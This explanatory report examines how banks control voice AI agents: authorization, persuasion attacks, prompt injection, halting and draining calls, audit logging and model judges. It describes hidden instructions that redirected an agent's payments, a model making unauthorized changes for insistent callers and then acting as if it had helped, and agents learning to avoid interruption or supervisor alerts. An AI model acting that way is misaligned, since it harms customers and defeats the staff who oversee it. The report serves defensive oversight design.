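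Who is speaking makes little difference to how current models respond. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduced VGBench, which tests whether a model stays silent when nobody is addressing it. In 400 of its 1,018 items, a user starts the conversation, then either that user or a bystander speaks a command, worded identically in both cases. Of six models without special training, the best stayed silent for 14% of the bystanders' commands. Another, Step-Audio-R1.1, chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystanders'.

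Training helped a great deal. A model trained on similar examples ignored 91.3% of the bystanders' commands and still chose the right tool for every command from the nearby user. But the bystander also sounded farther away and spoke after a pause, so the model may have learned to use distance and timing as well as voice. The test's rules required it to ignore the user's own commands when they sounded distant, and it ignored 60% of them. A bank's agent trained this way might ignore customers on speakerphone.

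A separate check before each action is another option. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, propose that an agent act without asking only if

*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *C*)

where *p* is the probability that an authorized person addressed the agent and that it heard the request correctly. *G* is the benefit of a correct action, *C* is the cost of a wrong one and *κ* is the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the caller was talking to it, 97% sure that she was authorized and 96% sure of her words. If these are independent, *p* is about 91%. With *G* at 10 and *κ* at 1, it can act on a request where a mistake costs 1, because the threshold is just under 91%. For a payment where a mistake costs 490, the threshold is 99.8%, so it should ask.

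On recorded audio, such checks cut the share of side remarks that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The agent still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming that its questions resolved any doubt. That assumption fails if a fraudster answers the questions.

Authority is harder to track when several people share an agent. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of two to seven people with different goals and permissions, and tested four commercial voice agents that could use tools. The agents made at least one unauthorized tool call in 21.8% to 71.8% of these sessions, though many sessions still ended with the right result. GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest success rate, which fell from 65.4% to 52.5% when the researchers disallowed sessions with unauthorized calls. Seeduplex 3.0 fell from 50.0% to 26.0%.

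The tools in μ-Bench made these errors possible because they accepted whatever identity the agent declared. In one restaurant session, Gemini 3.8 Live twice looked up a reservation for a diner who had no permission, using another diner's identity. It also refused a third diner's permitted request to split the bill. Most bank calls involve fewer people, but the same weakness would matter on a joint account.

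A bank should therefore take permissions from its own records and attach them to the call, so that the model cannot set them. The daughter's session might let her ask about her father's balance but not add a payee. For riskier changes, the bank can ask the account holder to approve the details in its app. This helps against a bystander who shouts an order, but much less against a fraudster who has persuaded the account holder.

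### What holds when the caller persuades the model

A caller may also pressure the agent into breaking its rules. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) observed an open voice model making unauthorized changes for insistent callers and then ending the conversation as if it had helped. They suggest that an emotional tone has more force in audio than in a transcript, but did not count these cases or compare them with text. After they trained the model with rewards for completing tasks correctly, it made wrong changes in 10% of τ-Voice tasks, down from 23%. This is a large improvement, but a bank could not rely on the model to protect an account. Benchmarks such as *SpeechJBB* (2026) test spoken attempts to get around a model's safety training, and Latif and colleagues write that defenses lag behind attacks.

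| Limit | Holds if the caller persuades the model? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in the payment system | Yes | The agent refunds the wrong fee for less than $200 |
| List of approved payees | Yes | The agent pays the wrong person on the list |
| Identity check in separate software | Yes | Somebody else knows the customer's details |
| Restricted access to data | Yes | The agent reads permitted data to a bystander |
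| Speech filter that uses a model | Not reliably | A false sentence sounds ordinary and passes |
| Instruction in the prompt | Not reliably | The agent does anything its tools allow |

The limits marked "yes" hold only if every route to the action passes through the check and the check relies on the bank's records instead of the model's output. The customer's agreement is a weak point. Sankar and colleagues' software accepts each confirmation only once and for one exact action, but its formal guarantee does not cover how ordinary conversation is turned into a record of consent. If a voice agent mishears "no" as "go", the payment system may receive an approval that looks valid.

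An enforced limit still allows harmful actions that fall within it. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues hid instructions to send money to an attacker in the data the agent read. The gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight of 288 cases the agent sent money to a payee the customer had used before, which the policy allowed. A bank can reduce such losses with lower caps, but it cannot tell from the cap alone whether the customer wanted the payment.

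Checks on tool calls cannot stop an agent from making false statements. Attacks whose harm lay in what the agent said still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases with Sankar and colleagues' gate in place, compared with 41.0% without it. A bank can reduce the risk by having software generate statements about money, such as "We have refunded $200," directly from its records, but the model could still add something untrue in the next sentence.

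What an agent tells a customer can cost the company money even if the agent cannot make payments. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement fare. A bank's voice agent with a $200 refund cap can still promise a customer $350, and the bank may have to pay it.

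## How does an operator halt, take over or change an agent that is taking calls?

A refund cap will not stop a voice agent from promising customers refunds that the payment system will refuse. If the agent keeps making these promises, bank staff have to step in. They may need to take over one call, switch off one function or take the agent off every line, and then change the agent before it takes calls again.

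### From one call to the whole service

| Control | What changes | What callers experience |
|---|---|---|
| Take over one call | A supervisor replaces the agent | One caller talks to a person |
| Disable one tool | Software refuses, for example, every payment request | The agent still answers other questions |
| Divert new calls | New callers reach staff or a keypad menu | Calls in progress finish with the agent |
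| Stop every call | The agent goes silent on all lines | Everyone moves to staff or a menu at once |

A supervisor who takes over a call has to stop the agent from acting before she starts talking. If she only mutes it, the agent may still process her conversation with the customer about a payment and send the payment. The software should block the agent's tool calls, hold any pending payment, silence the agent and then connect her. Supervisors also cannot find every bad call by listening in. If 400 calls are in progress, ten supervisors can follow only ten of them, or 2.5%, so software has to flag likely problems, such as a caller who has twice rejected the details the agent read back.

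The switch that disables a tool belongs in the software that receives tool calls, not in the prompt. If the tool makes payments, the software should also notify the agent that payments are unavailable, or the agent may keep offering them. Payments that the bank has already accepted will continue unless the bank holds them separately.

Engineers call the third control draining. If calls last five minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, 400 calls fall to about 147 after five minutes, 54 after ten and seven after twenty. In total, callers spend about 2,000 more minutes talking to a faulty agent. If the fault harms one caller every 500 minutes, draining harms four people, while an immediate stop interrupts 400. Draining is then better unless each harm is more than 100 times as bad as an interruption. A large payment to a stranger could be that bad, but a wrong branch opening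 time is not. Disabling payments first often makes draining acceptable, because the agent can then do harm only through what it tells callers.

### A safe state for a telephone call

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define one. For a telephone call, a workable definition has three conditions:

- The caller is not listening to silence.
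- No action is in doubt. The bank knows the status of everything the caller requested, or has given a named person the job of finding out and told the caller so.
- The caller can reach a person, or a simpler system that works without the agent.

Hanging up on the customer with the $480 payment would meet none of these conditions, because she would not know whether her rent payment had gone through and would have to call again to ask. A keypad menu is a reasonable substitute for the agent when a caller is checking a balance, but some callers, such as one describing chest pain, need a person.

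### A halt with 400 calls in progress

Suppose a large bank discovers at 10:00 that its agent has sent two payments to people the customers never named. The agent is on 400 calls. On 340 of them, no payment is under way. On 40, the agent has prepared a payment but not sent it. On 15, the bank can still cancel the payment, and on five it does not know the outcome. The bank has 25 staff free.

| Time after the order | What the bank's software does |
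|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Refuses all new payment requests from the agent, including the 40 it has prepared |
| 1 second | Holds the 15 payments it can still cancel, and looks up the other five by their identifiers |
| 2 seconds | Sends new calls to a keypad menu |
| 3 seconds | Silences the agent on all 400 calls and plays a recording |
| 15 seconds | Puts the 60 callers with payments in the queue for staff, and offers the other 340 the menu or a callback |

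The recording might tell callers that the automated assistant has stopped and that a member of staff will explain what happened to any payment they requested. It has to be a stored file because the bank can no longer trust the agent to explain anything.

Staff should first answer the 20 callers whose payments are on hold or in doubt. If each conversation takes 10 minutes, 25 callers reach a person at once, another 25 after 10 minutes and the last 10 after 20 minutes. If all 400 waited for staff instead, the last caller would wait two and a half hours.

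New callers are an even bigger problem. A line with 400 five-minute calls in progress receives about 80 new calls a minute, but 25 staff can finish only 2.5 a minute, so most callers will have to use the menu or accept a callback. A bank that scrapped its old phone menu when it introduced the voice agent may have no safe state for them.

Halting the agent also doesn't help the customers it harmed earlier that morning. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, addressed this in a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the US government's new term for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it suggests that after a "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and independently verify that it has finished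 putting things right. In this example, the bank would have to check every payment the faulty version had made since its first day.

### Who may order a halt

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC and two other US federal regulators want to know how banks can shut down autonomous systems. The OCC's framework covers "kill switches" for agents that act incorrectly, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

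A supervisor on shift should be able to use all four controls alone, including at night. A mistaken halt causes long queues, but waiting for a manager's approval may let the agent send more wrong payments. Restarting should require a second person and evidence that the fault is gone. The bank must also protect the switch, because an attacker with access to it could shut down the telephone service.

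Some faults spread too quickly for a person to notice. One payment to a payee the customer never named is reason enough for software to disable payments. Other signs matter only when they become frequent. If callers normally reject a read-back in 2% of calls, a bank taking 80 calls a minute would expect about eight such calls every five minutes. An alarm set to go off at 20 in five minutes would do so by chance about once every two weeks, if calls came in at that rate day and night. If a fault raised the share to 6%, the alarm would catch it in the first five minutes about four times out of five.

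That alarm could safely disable one tool without human approval. But a person should usually decide whether to stop all calls, because a false alarm would disrupt 400 conversations.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

A bank that rents its voice model can lose all 400 conversations at once if the supplier's service fails. The bank's telephone software should detect when the model's reply is a few seconds overdue and then play the recording. This works only if the recording, the menu and the call routing do not depend on the same supplier.

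A second supplier's model could take new calls, provided the bank has already tested it with the same tools and instructions. It could also continue calls in progress if the bank stores the task state outside the first model. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the OCC contemplates an inventory that lists each AI system's provider, permissions and fail-over arrangements.

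Suppliers also replace their models, and a newer model can be worse at a particular task. Salimi and colleagues found that newer Gemini models were worse at continuing after a backchannel, and He and colleagues found that GPT Realtime 2 was worse than its predecessor at giving an urgent result first. A bank whose agent switched automatically to the latest model could have introduced either fault overnight.

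To avoid this, if the supplier offers one, the bank should request a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the contract should give the bank enough notice to test the replacement. The bank can also play the same recorded calls to the agent every night, which may reveal a change the supplier has not announced.

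### Changing the agent and changing it back

The model, prompt, tools, speech components and interruption thresholds all affect what the agent does, so the bank should give each combination a version number and record which version handled each call. Any change creates a new version that needs testing, because even an instruction to be brief might lead the agent to leave out a fee. Each round of tests should cover interruptions, corrections, handovers and limits, since a change meant to improve one can damage another.

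After testing, the bank can release the new version to a small share of calls. If the bank takes 10,000 calls a day and a fault affects 5% of calls handled by the new version, releasing it to 1% of calls harms about five callers a day instead of 500. But at 1%, a fault that affects one call in 1,000 would appear only about once every ten days. A change to payments should therefore stay limited to a small share of calls for longer than a change to the greeting.

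The bank can roll back a faulty version by sending new calls to the previous one, which must still be installed and compatible with the current tools. Rolling back does not reverse payments the faulty version made or fix the notes it saved, and the previous version may read those notes on the customer's next call.

### What supervisors say about changes

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their model risk guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, so it does not cover a voice agent built on a language model. For the models it does cover, the guidance ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how extensively a model changes. It also advises banks to validate and monitor vendor products, even when the vendor withholds the code.

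The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap. Steptoe reports that, according to the framework, testing a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or third parties can change its behavior. Mayer Brown explains that, before launch and after a material change, a bank may document what a system is for, what it can access and when to suspend it. The OCC suggests writing these limits in testable terms. For example, "may not waive fees" is easier to test than "handles customer inquiries."

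The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, has asked how examiners can distinguish controlled experimentation from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A release to 1% of callers, with a written condition for rolling it back, would be good evidence of control.

Insurance regulators have also addressed change in general terms. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, published a model bulletin that many states have adopted. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to test and retest their AI systems and watch for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change.

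For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can make planned changes without a new submission if the FDA has authorized a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. Such a plan could suit planned improvements to an agent that assesses symptoms, but a supplier's unannounced model update would be hard to describe in advance. An agent that only books appointments would generally not be a medical device.

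### Whether an agent can learn to avoid being stopped

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If people interrupt it during training, it may learn to avoid whatever leads to an interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person has to shut the robot down, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes brought in.

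Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The probability that it takes action *a* becomes

*θI* × *π*ᵢₙₜ(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) × *π*(*a*)

where *π* is the agent's own policy and *π*ᵢₙₜ is the imposed one, such as "stand still". *I* is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and *θ* limits how often one takes effect. The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns, in the long run, to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. It then has no learned reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

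Whether an agent learns to avoid supervisor takeovers depends on its learning method. Suppose an agent on a call can expect a reward of 0.8 if it continues normally and 0.2 if a supervisor takes over, which happens half the time. Q-learning values the agent's last step by the best it could do next, which is 0.8. Sarsa values it by what actually happens next, which averages 0.5, so a Sarsa agent would prefer an option worth 0.6 that never leads to a takeover. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and show that Sarsa is too if, during an interruption, it learns from the action its own policy would have chosen.

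The conditions are poorly suited to a telephone line. The proof for these methods assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. A bank cannot let an agent try every action on customers' accounts. *θ* also has to start below 1 to leave room for exploration, so the stop button sometimes fails while the agent is learning, which no bank should accept on live calls.

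Language models also usually learn by other methods, often policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods of this kind could easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes policy gradients as not safely interruptible but sometimes fixable.

When a voice agent's model stays fixed during service, supervisor takeovers can distort what it learns only if the bank uses its calls to train the next version. If the bank rewards calls that end without a supervisor, the new agent may learn to avoid the words that alert one. If the bank counts every takeover as a success, the agent may learn to provoke takeovers on difficult calls. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving out the interrupted calls is also likely to introduce a bias. The bank can check for these problems by having people review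 a random sample of calls. If a new version triggers fewer alerts but reviewers find just as many errors, it may have learned to avoid triggering alerts.

Draining raises the question of how to get an agent to prepare its current tasks for an interruption it knows is coming, without resisting it. Orseau and Armstrong left this question open and thought it might need a completely different solution.

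In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for a brake that does not depend on what the model has learned. He wrote that companies need someone with the authority to suspend a model or switch it off at any point in its work, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* says the brake would work even if the model did not recognize its mistake. A bank is well placed to build one because it controls both the telephone line and the payment software, but it still needs accurate records to know when to use the brake.

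Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and prohibits them from hiding traces of their actions from human auditors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

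InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that one of the code's test scenarios checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the finished steps on its own initiative. A bank agent halted during a payment should behave the same way. If it tried to recover the payment by itself while a member of staff was issuing a refund, the customer could get her money back twice.

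## What must be recorded so that a call can be audited?

After an agent is halted, the bank may still need to establish what it did beforehand. Suppose the customer with the $480 payment complains a month after her call that she told the agent to stop and it sent the money anyway. Nobody from the bank was on the line, and the agent may now run on a new model, so the bank has to rely on what it recorded at the time.

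Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies authorizing a payment, her bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. A log entry for the payment is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized it.

| Record | What the bank cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| The caller's audio, on its own channel | Whether she said "wait" or "great" |
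| The agent's audio, with the playback boundary | Whether she had heard the amount when she said "yes" |
| The transcript, with the recognizer's confidence in each word | Whether the recognizer missed "wait" or the model ignored it |
| The time of each interruption signal | Whether the software noticed her at all |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent requested, and whether the money had left |
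| The versions of the model, prompt and policy rules | Which instructions applied, and which other customers the same fault affected |
| Escalation events | Whether she asked for a person, and who took over the payment |
| One clock for everything above | What happened first |

The bank should record the agent and the caller on separate channels, because the agent's voice can cover a caller's quiet "wait" in a mixed recording. It should also keep the caller's audio as it arrived, before echo cancellation, because the canceller could remove the "wait" and leave no sign in the processed audio that the caller had objected.

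Small clock errors can reverse the outcome of a dispute. Suppose a customer started to object 0.3 seconds before the money left. If the phone recording's clock is 0.5 seconds ahead of the payment software's clock, the combined log will show her objecting 0.2 seconds after the money left. The bank should synchronize its clocks and log any remaining difference between them.

In PACE, the playback software by Wang and colleagues, each slice of microphone sound arrives with the playback position, so the order of her words and the agent's does not depend on comparing two clocks. The payment software still needs a synchronized clock.

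### What a transcript leaves out

Negi and colleagues call a transcript "an imperfect record of what was heard, rendered, or executed". It can contain misheard words and sentences that never played, and a transcript laid out in turns also hides overlapping speech. For example, it may place a caller's "No, wait" after the agent's whole sentence, although the caller spoke in the middle of it.

PACE's output ledger records the audio and the playback position, and it can label a stretch of speech as a proposal or a request for confirmation. It also gives each of the agent's turns a status, such as playing, complete or revoked. An auditor could use these labels and statuses to find every payment that followed a proposal the caller had cut short. But PACE keeps only a limited stretch of recent audio, because it is designed to repair the conversation. A bank would have to copy the ledger and the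 full audio into permanent storage.

A speech-to-speech model responds to the caller's audio, and any transcript of her words is a by-product, so there may be no text of what led to the payment. The transcript may contain "wait" even if the model responded as though she had said "great". Only the audio records what the model received, so a bank that deleted it after transcription to protect privacy would have a tool call but no reliable evidence of what prompted it.

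### What a model's explanation is worth

If the bank gave the model the log and asked why it sent the payment, the answer would be weak evidence. The model has no memory of its earlier computation, so it would generate a new, plausible account from the log. The answer would probably be that the customer confirmed the amount, whether or not she did.

Explanations that a model writes before acting are better evidence, but they can also leave out the real cause. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why an auditor cannot assume that an explanation is complete. The bank should check these explanations against other records.

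Replaying the call is a better way to find the cause. Suppose the bank suspects that the agent treated an "mm-hm" as consent. It can play the recording to the same version of the agent 100 times, with mock tools so that no money moves, and then another 100 times with the "mm-hm" silenced. If the agent sends the payment in 90 of the first 100 runs and 4 of the second 100, the "mm-hm" almost certainly caused it. This works only if the bank kept the audio, prompt and settings, and the supplier still offers that version of the model.

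The bank would still be responsible if the model were found to be at fault. In October 2026, three New York City agencies declared that a business cannot avoid responsibility for breaking the law by relying on AI, according to Legal 500.

### What the law requires firms to keep

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It does not mention audio, interruptions or playback, so a voice agent's provider has to work out which events to record.

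According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these are not yet binding. They cover only logs the deployer controls, so when a vendor hosts the agent, the contract should give the bank its own copy to use in a dispute.

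Other rules depend on the industry and the purpose of the call.

| Rule | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment rules (MiFID II) | Recordings of calls about client orders | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| US commodity trading rules | Recordings that certain firms must make of calls leading to a trade | At least one year |
| US debt collection rules (Regulation F) | Call recordings, if the collector makes them | Three years after the call |
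| US electronic payment rules (Regulation E) | Evidence of compliance | Two years |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Compliance documents, but not medical records as such | Six years |
| German patient records law | The record of a patient's treatment | Ten years after treatment ends |
| New York City's proposal on automated customer service | Interactions and evidence of compliance | Three years |

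No rule in force clearly requires a bank to record the rent payment call. MiFID II covers orders for investments, and Regulation E excludes some one-off transfers that customers request by telephone. The best reason to record it is that the bank may need to prove what happened.

Keeping logs for six months would often be too short to settle payment disputes. EU customers generally have up to 13 months after a payment to report that they did not authorize it. If a bank deleted its logs after six months and the customer complained after eight, the bank would still have to prove its case but would have lost most of its evidence.

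New York City's proposal would require records in machine-readable form, according to National Law Review. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that businesses would have to keep the contracts and licenses for the system. These documents would help an inspector tell whether the business or its vendor controlled a setting. The city has also adopted stricter rules for debt collectors, who would have to keep searchable logs of every contact and dispute for three years after their last collection activity. But in July 2025 the city postponed the rules for the third time, without setting a new date, according to Mondaq's *New York City Pushes Back Compliance Date Of Amended Debt-Collection Rules*.

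In health care, the status of a recording depends on how staff use it. If a nurse relies on the agent's notes about a patient's chest pain, those notes probably belong in the medical record, and US state law usually determines how long the clinic must keep them. Under HIPAA, patients can generally obtain records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. The clinic must also be able to check who has used the systems that hold this information.

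A written retention policy does not prove that the logs exist. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many mid-sized companies have such a policy but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A bank can check whether its logs are available and usable by picking an old call at random and asking staff to reconstruct it.

### Consent, card codes and deletion

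US federal law allows a company to record a call if one party consents, and the company can be that party. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, and a caller can sue for $5,000 per violation. In the EU, a company may have a legal ground other than consent for recording a call, but it still has to tell callers that it is recording.

If the customer interrupts the recording notice after "This call may be", a responsive voice agent stops talking, and she never hears that the bank is recording her. As with a loan disclosure, the software should replay the notice and log when it has finished. The vendor's access to the call can also matter. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that Google was an outside listener on customer service calls because it could use data from its call center software for its own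 purposes.

Some details should never enter the permanent record. The card industry's security standard, which binds merchants through their contracts, prohibits them from keeping a card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment is authorized, even in encrypted form. If the caller reads the code aloud, it may end up in the audio, the transcript, the model's history and the arguments of a tool call. Pausing the recording keeps the code out of the audio, but if the agent misstates the amount during the pause, the recording won't include the error. A better method is to have the caller type the code on the phone's keypad and use software that sends it straight to the payment processor and masks the tones in the recording.

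The need for evidence also conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A bank needs a schedule for deletion because storage costs will not force it to delete anything. Telephone audio takes up 8,000 bytes per second per channel, so a five-minute call on two channels needs 4.8 megabytes, and 10,000 such calls a day need about 17.5 terabytes a year.

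Redaction removes sensitive details and keeps the rest. For example, a transcript might retain "Pay $480 to" and replace the landlord's name with a code. Automatic redaction misses some details. If 2,000 callers a day read out a card number and the software catches 99% of the numbers, 20 a day remain in the files.

Staged deletion removes the most sensitive records first. A bank might delete the audio of calls that were only about opening hours after 30 days, and the audio of payment calls after 14 months, once the period for reporting a payment has passed. It could keep a redacted transcript, the interruption times and the tool calls for five years. If a customer disputes a payment, the bank should suspend deletion for that call. The exact periods are a matter of judgment, but the bank should be able to justify each one.

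### Tamper evidence and access

A customer may suspect that the bank changed the log after she complained. The bank can make changes detectable with a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code and *H* is the hash function. Moving the customer's "wait" by half a second in record 50 changes the code for that record and every code after it.

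An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes. If the bank sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, the administrator could rewrite only the entries made since the last code was sent. Write-once storage also prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until its retention period ends. US securities brokers must keep electronic records either in write-once storage or in a system that preserves every change. MiFID II firms must store call recordings so that nobody can alter or delete the original.

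If the hash chain contains the audio's hash instead of the audio, the bank can delete the recording without breaking the chain. However, a hash does not hide short details, because anyone could find a three-digit code from its hash by trying all 1,000 possibilities. The software should therefore add a long random value to the detail before hashing, and delete that value along with the detail.

Neither method detects a false entry or an event that the software never logged. An auditor can look for missing calls by comparing the log with the telephone provider's bill. If the provider billed 10,000 calls and the log contains 9,990, ten are missing. Comparing the log with the bank's payment records can also reveal payments without a matching tool call.

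Access to call records should depend on what each person needs to do. A reviewer checking politeness can work from redacted text, while someone investigating the $480 dispute needs the audio. Engineers who change the agent should not be able to delete its logs, and the system should log everyone who opens a call record. In the EU, the customer can normally get a copy of her personal data, including her recorded voice, within a month. The bank has to check her identity first, because a fraudster could learn a great deal from the recording.

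An outside auditor needs read-only access and the hashes that the outside party holds. Regulators can also demand records. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities, and the New York City commissioner behind the chatbot proposal can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale.

### Choosing calls for review

Complaints will not reveal every fault, because some customers do not notice when something goes wrong. But people cannot review every call. In a 2026 study of voice agents in retail and telecom, tracing each error through a conversation took reviewers 24 to 36 minutes per case, or a full working day for 10 to 15 cases.

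Suppose a bank's agent takes 300,000 calls a month and makes a serious mistake in 300 of them, or one in 1,000. A random sample of 250 calls has only about a 22% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. If software flags 3,000 risky calls, such as those in which the caller interrupted just before a payment, and these include 180 of the 300 mistakes, reviewers who check 250 flagged calls should find about 15.

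The bank needs samples of both flagged and unflagged calls, because it can't learn about the other 120 mistakes from the flagged calls. To estimate the total number of mistakes, it has to weight each reviewed flagged call as 12 calls and each of the 250 reviewed unflagged calls as 1,188. One mistake in the unflagged sample would raise the estimate by more than 1,000, so the bank should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions. Reviewing 500 calls a month would occupy about two people full time if each reviewed 10 to 15 a day.

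Ordinary software can check every call for contradictions between records. It can find payments made after the caller asked to stop, confirmations given before the amount had finished playing, and calls in which the agent announced a transfer but nobody answered. These checks need accurate logs but no judgment about the quality of the conversation.

### Model judges compared with people

Many companies also use a language model to score every call. The retail and telecom study, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), tested how closely such scores match people's. It compared three human raters with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a customer-service software company. The table compares the models with the human rater they used as the baseline.

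| | Telecom: person | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: person | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Goals reached after a mishearing | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turn efficiency (1 is ideal) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

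The judges' scores were close to the rater's for how efficiently the agent used its turns. The scores differed most on whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation before an irreversible action, such as a cancellation or a charge. In telecom, all three raters gave scores of at least 0.79, so the gap does not depend on one unusual rater.

Singh and colleagues define a high score to mean that the agent asked before acting. By that definition, the judges treated about 80% of the irreversible actions in telecom as unconfirmed, while the baseline rater treated fewer than 1% that way. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that people are stricter about safety. If a bank used such a judge as an alarm on 1,000 payments a day, it could receive about 800 alerts, nearly all of which a person would dismiss. The researchers suggest that the judges were inconsistent about transfers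 to staff, sometimes crediting the agent for handing over a risky request and sometimes penalizing it for leaving the task unfinished.

The judges overestimated how well the agent recovered from errors. In telecom, they scored the agent as reaching the caller's goal after a mishearing at least five times as often as the baseline rater did. They also often counted less than one turn of recovery per error, although recovering takes at least one. A bank that relied on these scores could overlook customers who never got the right amount into the system.

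The human ratings were also imperfect. For one group of telecom calls, the three raters' recovery counts averaged 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. Some of their scores for the share of necessary clarifications that the agent requested were above 1, which is impossible. One rater's retail scores were identical under all three test configurations.

The study compared average scores, not verdicts on individual calls, so a judge could match the average and still pick out the wrong calls. Singh and colleagues propose correcting the judges' scores to match people's. This seems more promising in retail, where the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 across ten measures, than in telecom, where the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59. Even a good correction would fix only the average, so the bank would still not know which customer's payment lacked a confirmation. The study also did not measure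 interruptions or overlapping speech.

Judges that listen to the audio could in principle cover those. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 209 two-channel recordings from a Salesforce customer-support agent. On six of eight measures, such as clarity and pronunciation, its score on a five-point scale was within one point of the average of three human raters in 60% to 92% of recordings. Agreement was easier to reach because the raters gave most recordings high marks. On handling of accents, where the human average was 4.88, a judge that always gave 5 would also have agreed with them nearly every time.

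In a harder test, the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound. People lowered their clarity scores for all eight, but Gemini didn't lower its score for any of them. Simple signal-processing software can detect this distortion and send the call to a person. None of the eight measures covered whether the caller had authorized an action, so a good score would not help settle the $480 dispute.

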